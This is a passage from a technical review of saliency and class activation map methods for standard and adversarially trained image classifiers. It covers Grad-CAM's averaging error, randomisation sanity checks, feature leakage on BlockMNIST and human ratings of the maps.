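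A further experiment by Santos and colleagues suggests why. They computed Integrated Gradients maps for successive hidden layers as well as for the pixels. Near the input, the maps agreed well for two robust networks but poorly for two standard ones. By the last block of layers, the standard networks' maps agreed almost as well as the robust networks' maps. If adversarial training mostly affects the early layers, its effect should show more in gradient maps, which are computed back through every layer to the pixels, than in Grad-CAM maps, which are computed back only to a layer near the end.

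Santos and colleagues try to explain why robust networks' maps resemble each other by extending Etmann and colleagues' result for linear classifiers. Two classifiers that are equally robust on an image have the same alignment with it, so Santos and colleagues argue that the classifiers' maps should be similar. But maps with equal alignment can still differ. For the image (1, 0), the weights (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have an alignment of 0.6 but point in very different directions. The argument works only if the two classifiers are equally robust on every possible image, which similar average accuracy under attack does not establish.

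They also note that their finding may conflict with the noise tests on RIVAL10. They object that the RIVAL10 study gave no uncertainty estimates and seemed to include few settings for the robust ResNets. The later tests on twenty networks partly address the objection about settings. Both findings can be true, since a background that is dim on the saliency map can still have a large total effect.

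These findings may not carry over to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention. Nourelahi and colleagues and Santos and colleagues left transformers out, and the adversarially trained networks in the RIVAL10 study were all ResNets. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) benchmarks 13 map methods on eight convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks, and finds that CAM maps are less stable on transformers in which every patch can exchange information with every other. Attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, gave consistently stable maps, but they located objects poorly. The preference for Grad-CAM may therefore be specific to convolutional networks.

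### Ratings by students

Localisation scores compare a saliency map with a rectangle around the labelled object. Bhusal and colleagues also asked people what they thought of the maps. For each of three datasets, they trained a standard network, a robust network, and a robust network with an added block that blurs an early layer's feature maps. They scored the saliency maps on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

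As the previous section described, the robust networks' gradient maps were sparser and changed less when noise was added to the image, but changed more relative to the change in the network's scores. This relative instability rose on all three datasets, most visibly on Fashion-MNIST, from 11.03 to 13.12. The blurring block reduced it to 11.77 there and by smaller amounts on the other two datasets, but the maps remained slightly less stable on this measure than the standard network's on all three.

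To measure faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, which replaces the pixels a map ranks highest with values estimated from their neighbours and records how quickly accuracy falls. A higher score means a faster fall. Adversarial training hardly changed the score for plain gradients, from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette. Scores for Integrated Gradients maps rose more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette.

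ROAD avoids the main problem with Deletion because it counts correct answers instead of adding up probabilities, and all the images start out correctly classified. But a less confident network may change its answer sooner for the same loss of evidence, so even these modest gains could be partly due to confidence.

The human study had 65 participants, all graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each saw plain gradient maps from the three networks for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced which map. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the network's decision and whether it made them trust the network's classification. At the end, they chose which of the three maps, shown side by side, was easiest to understand.

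| Network | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Robust | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Robust, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

People clearly preferred the robust networks' maps, although a rating of about 3 is the neutral point of the scale. The participants were probably not responding to faithfulness, because Bhusal and colleagues' faithfulness scores for the same kind of map barely differed between the standard and robust networks. Participants could see the object but not what the network used, and their comments also suggest that they were not judging faithfulness. They called the standard network's maps "too noisy" and said that the blurred network's maps "better matches the object".

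### Ratings by radiologists

Specialists might be better judges, since they know which parts of a scan matter for a diagnosis. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021), Han, Nebelung and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate gradient maps for 100 chest X-rays, 100 knee MRI images and 100 CT images of lung tumours. The scale ran from 0 (unrelated to the disease) to 5 (pointing to it unambiguously).

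They compared three ResNet-50s for each type of scan. One had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training. These two differed in batch normalisation, which rescales hidden values according to their average and spread. One used the same normalisation for clean and attacked images, and the other normalised them separately, as AdvProp does.

| Scan | Standard | Adversarial, shared normalisation | Adversarial, separate normalisation |
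|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The radiologists found the standard networks' maps close to useless. They rated the best maps much higher, but even these averaged less than 3, the score for a "definite partial correlation" with the disease. With separate normalisation, the adversarially trained networks were about as accurate as the standard ones on clean scans, so lower accuracy can't explain their better ratings. Separate normalisation also helped these networks generalise to 22,433 X-rays from another institution, where their accuracy nearly matched the standard network's.

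Han and colleagues also checked whether any extra variety in the training images would have had the same effect. They trained two more networks on X-rays with random noise added, and one radiologist rated 100 maps from each. The averages were 1.14 with weak noise, 1.35 with strong noise and 2.14 with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore does something that noise does not. Still, the noise-trained networks scored about twice as high as the standard network had in the main study, which fits Smilkov and colleagues' finding that training on noise gives cleaner maps. (The main study had six raters, so the comparison is rough.)

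### Preferred maps and faithful maps

The radiologists' scale measures how well the map matches the disease, so it depends on the same assumption as the Pointing Game. On the knee scans, for example, maps from the network with shared normalisation often highlighted fluid in the joint instead of the torn ligament. Han and colleagues count this against the maps because fluid has many causes. But fluid often accompanies a tear, and the network may well have learned to rely on it. If so, the maps were rated low for accurately showing what the network used.

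Confusing the two qualities does the most harm when a network has learned something wrong. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi cite pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers that relied on marks specific to particular hospitals. A faithful map of such a classifier would highlight the mark, which is what someone checking the classifier needs to see, but a radiologist using Han and colleagues' scale would have to give it 0. An unfaithful map that highlighted the lungs would hide the fault and get a high rating.

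A rating can still be useful if the aim is to direct a doctor's attention to the right part of a scan, because how the network reached its answer hardly matters for that purpose. But the rating only shows that the map looks helpful. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps make diagnoses more accurate. Nourelahi and colleagues say that one of the most objective tests would be to measure how much maps improve people's performance on a task, but that running this test for every combination of network and method would have cost too much.

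Researchers can also train a network to produce maps that people approve of. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, argue that adversarial training doesn't ensure that a network relies on meaningful features, even if its maps stay stable under attack. They add two penalties to the training loss, one for changes in the Grad-CAM map when the image is attacked and one for differences between the map and a mask of the region that should matter. They report better accuracy under attack and on unfamiliar kinds of images, which is some evidence that the network's behaviour changed along with its maps. But once a network is trained to make its maps cover the right region, a map that does so is no longer evidence of what the network uses, and only tests of behaviour can show that.

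### People as labellers of a robust network's features

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people what a heat map showed rather than whether it was good. They used a ResNet-50 trained against attacks of ℓ2 norm 3, because earlier work had found that single hidden features of robust networks often correspond to something a person can name.

For each class, Singla and Feizi averaged each hidden feature's value over the images the network assigns to that class, then multiplied the average by the feature's weight for the class. The result is the feature's average contribution to the class score. They kept the five features with the largest contributions for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs.

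Five paid workers examined each pair. They saw the five images on which the feature was strongest, heat maps showing where it was active in each image, and versions of the images altered to make it stronger. They decided whether the feature showed part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi called the feature core if most workers chose the main object, and spurious otherwise.

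The altered images were needed because a heat map can correctly show where a network detected something without showing what it detected. One map covered both a cougar and the wires of a fence in front of it. Strengthening the feature produced more wire rather than more cougar.

The workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five top features were spurious. So even a robust network with clear, nameable features often relies on things that are not part of the object.

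Singla and Feizi then applied each feature's label to the 65 training images of the class on which the feature was strongest, 13 times as many as the workers had seen. To check that the labels still applied, they asked other workers to compare the heat maps for the five strongest and the five weakest of these images. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said that both groups showed the same thing. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the dataset to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It has 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs, and 357 classes have at least one spurious feature. In this larger dataset, 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones passed the check, so the spurious labels are somewhat less reliable than they appeared from the original figure.

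The heat maps can then serve as masks for testing other networks. Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much accuracy fell, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the map. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the selected pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

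Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones. This confirms that standard networks also use the features people labelled on the robust network. The two kinds of network therefore share at least some features, though their gradient maps look very different.

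## Whether class activation maps show where a network looked

The class activation maps (CAMs) of robust and standard networks look alike for most images. Either both kinds of network use evidence from much the same places, or the maps are too crude to show the difference. Grad-CAM has a known error that can make it highlight places a network ignores. Most of the networks in these comparisons are not affected by that error, but they are affected by other limits.

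### The averaging error

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which is the class score's gradient averaged over all the map's cells. This loses information if later layers treat the cells differently. Suppose a feature map has two cells with values (2, 2), and the final layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0. The class score is 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4, all of it from the first cell. The gradient is (2, 0), its average is 1, and the Grad-CAM map is 1 × (2, 2) = (2, 2). The second cell is as bright as the first, although it doesn't affect the class score.

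Averaging can also hide a negative weight. With position weights of (3, −1), the score is still 4 and the Grad-CAM map is still (2, 2), but the second cell is now evidence against the class.

Draelos and Carin pointed out this error and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

$$\text{HiResCAM}_c=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

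The symbol ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. For weights of (2, 0) the result is (4, 0), and for (3, −1) it is (6, −2). In both cases the cells add up to the score. Draelos and Carin prove that this holds, apart from a constant bias, for any network with a single linear layer after its last convolution. If several dense layers follow the last convolution, neither method has this guarantee.

To measure Grad-CAM's error in practice, the researchers altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that each ended in one linear layer without pooling. HiResCAM supplied the true contributions, so its error was zero by definition. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, the Grad-CAM maps differed from the true contributions for every kind, most of all for aeroplanes and birds. Although Grad-CAM was less accurate, crowd workers who compared its maps with HiResCAM's for 250 pairs of image and class more often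 judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object for most classes. In the ResNet, Grad-CAM also had a slightly better localisation score, measured by overlap with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM).

The error can matter in medicine. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

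### Why ResNets mostly escape it

In networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as the standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging changes nothing. The proof by Draelos and Carin that CAM and Grad-CAM agree at the last convolutional layer of such networks therefore extends to HiResCAM. (This assumes that the gradient is that of the raw class score. With the class probability instead, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still agree with each other but can differ from CAM, because the probability also depends on the other classes' weights.)

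Most comparisons of robust and standard networks' CAMs use networks of this kind. Mao and colleagues print maps from ResNet-50s, and the benchmark by Nourelahi and colleagues includes ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161. If the researchers used the last convolutional layer, the averaging error can't explain why the two kinds of map look alike, so the similarity is real, at least at the level of cells. AlexNet, which is also in the benchmark, has several dense layers at the end, so its Grad-CAM maps are less trustworthy.

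The protection depends on the network's final layers and disappears if someone changes them. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, with the same class at top left and bottom right. They gave each photograph its own final layers and cut all connections from the other three, so only the top-left photograph could affect the top-left score. Grad-CAM still highlighted both photographs of that class, because it took its weights from one corner and applied them to the whole grid. This happened with both a ResNet-152 and an older network, VGG19. Layer-CAM, which like HiResCAM keeps a separate gradient for each cell, did not have this problem.

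### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied the error with a theorem and a trained network. The theorem concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. Its weights are random, except that those for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the lower half.

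The theorem shows that Grad-CAM treats unused cells like used ones, but not that it would highlight them consistently after training. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so an unused cell has a negative value about half the time. Grad-CAM sets those negative values to zero, which alone makes the average positive.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16, a convolutional network with three dense layers at the end. They removed the last pooling step and fixed the first dense layer's weights at zero for the bottom nine of the final feature map's 14 rows. The top five rows also respond to pixels well below them, so the change cuts off only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. After training on ImageNet, the network had the correct class among its top five answers for 87.0% of test photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction.

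They then made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture has one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unused strip. The pictures in one set combine pieces of two photographs, and those in the other are AI-generated. The score in the table is the Euclidean length of the map's values inside the strip, divided by the Euclidean length of all the map's values. It measures how bright the strip is, not how often a method highlights it. A uniformly grey map would score about 49%.

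| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by the cells' values | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average gradient, with higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | Class score after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when the feature map is removed | 21.0% | 20.8% |
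| Opti-CAM | Search for the best weights for each image | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All methods that give a whole feature map a single weight put some brightness in the strip. These include Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients, so the cause is the single weight and not how a method calculates it.

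HiResCAM's maps were black across the bottom 61% of the image, although the network could use more than half of that area. The pixels in the usable part did affect the score, but only through cells higher up in the map. A class activation map shows the cells where evidence ends up, which may be far from the pixels it came from.

### Large cells and larger receptive fields

ResNets have that problem too, because it doesn't come from averaging. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer is a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each corresponding to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The smooth heat map laid over the photograph is an enlargement of those 49 numbers. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that the enlargement adds artefacts and obscures fine detail.

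Class activation maps locate small targets least reliably. A target that fills 4% of the photograph covers about two of the map's 49 cells. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) argues from the geometry of the grid that a target has to cover about four cells, or 8% of the image, before the map's brightest point can reliably fall inside it. In the paper's tests on brain scans and everyday photographs, the threshold was between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. Adding a finer layer to the map improved Pointing Game accuracy by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

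Such a coarse grid can't show whether a network relies on a dog's outline or on the fur just inside it, the difference that Zhang and Zhu inferred from gradient maps. The grid is even coarser on CIFAR-10, where the usual version of ResNet-18 ends in 4 × 4 cells. Networks with similar CAMs can therefore have very different gradient maps.

A cell's receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect it, is much larger than the cell's own square. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical width of 427 pixels for the last layer of a ResNet-50, nearly twice the width of the image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a pixel's influence falls off with distance from the centre in a bell curve, so the effective receptive field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Kim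 and colleagues averaged the gradient of the central cell over many photographs of birds and fitted such a curve, with a standard deviation of about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. On that curve, only about 5% of the influence within the image comes from the 32 × 32 square that the heat map would colour.

Much of the value of a hot cell over a dog's head may therefore come from the dog's body or the grass. Kim and colleagues measured only standard networks. If adversarial training widens or narrows receptive fields, a side-by-side figure of CAMs would not show it.

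An early test by Selvaraju and colleagues suggests that Grad-CAM maps only loosely match how much each part of an image affects the class score. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs and recorded how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.254, higher than for CAM (0.208) but still weak. Part of the mismatch may be due to the unnatural look of the covered photographs.

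CAMs also describe only the end of the network, which in a ResNet-50 is the last of 50 layers. Rao and colleagues note that Grad-CAM usually treats all the convolutional layers as preprocessing, which is much easier than working back to the pixels. When they computed Integrated Gradients at the final convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, it located objects about as well as Grad-CAM.

Several newer methods sharpen the map by combining layers or using object outlines from a separate model. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) cautions that a sharper map is not necessarily a better explanation, and that the outlines partly reflect the model that produced them.

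To judge such maps, researchers need images for which they know the right answer. Domeniconi and colleagues made some by placing coloured shapes on crowded cartoon scenes, using the same range of scenes for every class so that only the shape predicts the label. They then checked which faithfulness scores agreed with the known answer. Average Drop, which is widely used, agreed least. On ImageNet photographs, an almost uniformly grey map even scored about as well on it as real maps did. ROAD, the score that Bhusal and colleagues used for robust networks, was much more reliable, though it depends only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels, not on how bright they are.

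### Evidence that the picture leaves out

Researchers usually drop the negative cells of a class activation map and rescale the rest. As a result, a confident standard network and a less confident robust one can have identical maps, and even a map with almost no evidence for the class has a hot spot.

Even if CAMs kept their signs and scale, two networks could give identical answers and have different maps. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for a feature raises all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes every map. Suppose one feature map responds to an animal's head in the first cell, with values (4, 0), and another responds to snow in the second cell, with values (0, 4). If "dog" gives them weights of 1 and 0 and "wolf" gives them weights of 1 and 1, the CAMs are (4, 0) for "dog" and (4, 4) for "wolf". Adding 1 to both snow weights changes the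 maps to (4, 4) and (4, 8). The network's probabilities are unchanged for every image, but its map for "dog" now highlights the snow as strongly as the head.

Weight decay discourages such additions, so the effect is probably small in most trained networks. Subtracting one class's map from the other's removes the effect completely. In the example, "wolf" minus "dog" is (0, 4) both before and after the change, which correctly shows that the snow is the reason to prefer "wolf".

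Developers can also deliberately train a network to show misleading maps at unchanged accuracy, a problem that *DiffGradCAM* (2025) tries to solve.

### Different features behind the same map

Even a perfect map of where a network looked would not identify the features it detected there. A ResNet-50's CAM adds up 2,048 weighted feature maps, and the total for a cell does not show which maps contributed. Suppose that in one cell a fur feature and an outline feature both have the value 3. One network gives the fur a weight of 1 and the outline a weight of 0, and another does the reverse. Both CAMs show 3 in that cell, but only the first network would be misled by a dog-shaped patch of elephant skin.

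Something like this seems to happen in real networks. In the cue-conflict tests by Chen and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 classified images by shape rather than texture 22% of the time, and a robust one did so 70% of the time. Yet the CAMs that Nourelahi and colleagues made for a standard and a robust ResNet-50 look much alike. The two studies may have used the same robust network, since both report an accuracy of 36.11% for it under the same attack. The comparison is indirect, because the maps were made from ordinary photographs and the shape preferences were measured on artificial images. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone could have predicted such a large difference in behaviour from the maps.

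Researchers still often use CAMs to infer which features a network has learned. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) compares an ordinary network with one whose training data included images with the texture smoothed away. The second network's Grad-CAM maps cover more of each object, including its outline, and the paper interprets this as the network attending more to "overall holistic shape". But a fur detector would also produce a broad map, because fur covers the whole animal, and a detector for the shape of a beak would produce a narrow one.

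*Generalist++* (2025) makes a similar inference about networks trained to resist attack. It concludes that these networks capture "structural and shape cues" because their Grad-CAM maps highlight the object in CIFAR-10 images. It also says that a rival network confused an airplane with a bird because of the blue sky, which that network's map highlights. The paper shows only images that its own networks classified correctly and the rivals did not, so the selection favours its own networks. The explanation about the sky is plausible, but testing it would require changing the sky and checking whether the network's answer changes.

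Tests that alter the image are better suited to identifying features, but they are also imperfect. Burgert and colleagues caution that suppressing texture or shape never removes it completely, because the two are intertwined.

People struggle to tell from a map which feature mattered, even when the candidates are in different places. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which online workers looked at SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps for photographs with captions written on them, and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those maps are much finer than CAMs, so low resolution doesn't explain the workers' poor accuracy.

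## Tests of gradient maps on planted features and randomised networks

The most direct way to check a saliency map is to compute it for a network about which something is already known. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this for class activation maps by preventing a network from using the bottom of the image. For gradient maps, researchers have mostly either erased what a network learned, to see whether its maps change, or trained networks on images in which only one part can predict the label. The second test is more informative than the first, which is weak. It has shown that a standard and a robust network can rely on the same part of an image and still have very different gradient maps.

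### Random weights and shuffled labels

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It needs no neural network or training data, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed the two side by side and proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

One test resets a trained network's weights to random values one layer at a time, from last to first, and computes a new map at each stage. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that still looks the same cannot have depended on that learning. The other test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it fits more than 95% of them. The network can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on test images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the real labels,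 they do not show anything about how images relate to labels.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. They computed the rank correlation of the pixel values, both with and without their signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a correlation between the maps' edge directions.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps showed no change on any architecture or dataset, no matter how many layers were random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still covered most of the digit when the network was trained on shuffled labels.

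The results for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. After several blocks of an ImageNet network were given random weights, the map still showed the outline of a bird. Its unsigned correlation with the original map stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Like other methods that multiply gradients by the image, Integrated Gradients produces maps that retain shapes from the photograph itself.

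Itazuri and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produces similar maps for standard and robust networks. If the method mainly traces the edges in a photograph, we can learn little about the networks from this similarity. But later work, like the group's own check, has made it seem less certain that the method fails in this way.

Passing both tests shows that the gradient map depends on the network, but it is weak evidence that the map's bright pixels are the ones the network used. A program that used a network's weights only to seed a random-number generator, and printed the resulting noise, would produce a new pattern for every network and so pass both tests, even though the noise would explain nothing.

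### Objections and repairs

Failing the randomisation test may not mean much either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network's map should highlight that digit, but a random network preserves much of the image's structure, so its map may highlight the digit too. The two maps then match because of the images, whether or not the method is sound.

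They put this in the language of causal inference. The task affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on, so it confounds the comparison. To remove the confounding, one has to compare the maps on several tasks and average the differences:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map for image *x* and network *M*, $M_t$ is a network trained on task *t*, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test is the special case with only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

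Yona and Greenfeld therefore invented tasks for which a trained network's map should differ from a random network's. In one, they erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to spot the damaged images. In another, they joined small photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair with the class of the photograph from the first group. For the espresso and baboon, a random network's guided backpropagation map covered both photographs, but a trained network's map covered only the espresso. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on every such task. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps rather than similarity scores, but the difference is visible. They conclude that a carefully run test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

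Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the procedure itself. The similarity score rewards noise. For two patches *A* and *B*, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated static have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor tiny. The test counts low similarity as success, so static gets a nearly perfect score. A standard network's gradient map is much noisier than a robust network's, so on this measure the standard network's maps would probably do better for a reason that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

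The other fault is that weights are reset from the top layer down, which leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether trained or random. A faithful map should then leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation, and a method that lights it up is scored better for this error. ResNets add a further complication because their skip connections carry each block's input past the block unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the original ones.

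They also compared the methods on an occlusion test, which replaces parts of the photograph with a blurred copy and measures how the class probability changes. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, reversing the ranking from the weight test. Occlusion also relies on unnatural images, so this result shows that two imperfect tests disagree more than it vindicates guided backpropagation.

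Noise may explain why some methods pass the randomisation test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that don't modify the gradient computation were sensitive to random weights. It suggests that randomising the weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (from "model parameter randomisation test") averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and resets the layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse once the noise was gone, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It measures the complexity ξ of the map *e* of the trained network and the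 map *ê* of a fully random one, using the entropy of a histogram of their values, and reports the relative rise:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A random network should produce a less orderly map, so a larger rise in disorder counts as better. Guided backpropagation scored higher than plain gradients and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 finding.

The repaired tests are still not very reliable. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each test behaves under small changes to the images or weights. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test and both repaired versions averaged between 0.52 and 0.74. Every method the team tried gave at least somewhat different maps when the weights were randomised, so a yes-or-no version of the test no longer excludes any of them.

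### A digit and a decoy

Randomisation tests cannot show that a map marks the right pixels, because nobody knows which pixels those are. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset in which the right pixels are known. They used it to test whether pixels with larger gradients matter more to the network's prediction, as most uses of gradient maps assume.

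Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other holds a decoy, a square patch of straight and slanted lines that is the same for both classes. Each block is equally likely to be on top. The design imitates photographs, in which the object can appear in different places and the background also has edges.

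Shah and colleagues trained standard versions of a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network, along with robust versions of both, trained to resist ℓ2 attacks. All of them classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blacking out the whole decoy left their predictions unchanged on almost every image, which confirms that the networks relied on the digit.

The gradient maps of the standard networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted the digit but not the decoy. Across the test set, many more of the brightest pixels fell in the decoy block for the standard networks than for the robust ones. The result held for other pairs of digits, for all ten digits at once, and for training against ℓ∞ attacks.

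Training against ℓ2 attacks reduced the gradients on the decoy block just as well, so the sparsity penalty of ℓ∞ training cannot explain the reduction by itself.

### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues suspected that the digit's changing position caused the problem. They call their explanation *feature leakage*, in which the gradient at one image highlights places where useful features occur in other images. The block that holds the decoy in one image holds the digit in half of the others.

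To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. Standard networks trained on it had gradient maps that highlighted the digit but not the decoy. The decoy was the same as before, except that no digit ever appeared in its place. The networks also learned the digit's position, since their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing, when the digit moved to the bottom. The researchers also ruled out leftovers from the random starting weights, since gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

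The leaked gradient correctly measures the standard network's sensitivity to the decoy block. Drawing a faint stroke of a "1" there would shift the network's score, because the network detects digits there too. A viewer would be mistaken to conclude from the bright decoy that the network relied on it for this image.

A much simpler dataset allowed Shah and colleagues to prove that leakage occurs. An example *x* consists of *d* blocks of numbers:

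$$x=[\,\eta g_1,\;\dots,\;y\,u^*+\eta g_j,\;\dots,\;\eta g_d\,]$$

The label *y* is +1 or −1, *u*\* is a fixed signal pattern, each *g* is random noise, and η sets the noise level. The signal appears in only one block *j*, chosen at random from the first half, so blocks in the second half never contain it.

The theorem concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units. Earlier work had shown that training such a network, if it converges, produces a *max-margin* classifier, one that makes its narrowest correct decision as clear as possible for a given size of weights. Shah and colleagues prove that when η is below 1/(10*d*), there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same size on every block in the first half and is zero on the second half. The gradient therefore separates blocks that sometimes matter from blocks that never do, but does not show which block holds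 the signal in a given example.

A simple case with ten blocks of one number each and no noise shows why. Every example has a single 1 or −1 among its first five numbers and zeros elsewhere. A network can classify perfectly by adding up the first five numbers, and the classifier in the theorem effectively does this. A sum has the same gradient with respect to each of its terms, so when the first five numbers are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the map over them is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

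Adversarial training rules out that solution. An attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can lower the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the answer. Suppose a network instead ignores any number smaller than 0.4 in size and moves larger ones 0.4 closer to zero before adding. The attacker can cut the 1 to 0.65, which still contributes 0.25, and the other four numbers stay below the threshold, so the answer doesn't change. On the clean input, a tiny change to any of the zeros now has no effect, so the map is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

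Shah and colleagues trained a standard network and a robust one on this dataset, and both were 100% accurate. The standard network weighted all five positions equally, while the robust one, trained against attacks of size 0.35, singled out the position with the signal. The robust network's units had mostly negative biases, which work as thresholds of this kind.

The proof covers less than the experiments do. It shows that one max-margin classifier has feature leakage, but doesn't show that training must produce that classifier. For robust networks, Shah and colleagues only conjecture the form of the max-margin classifier, and prove that its gradient would be free of leakage if they are right.

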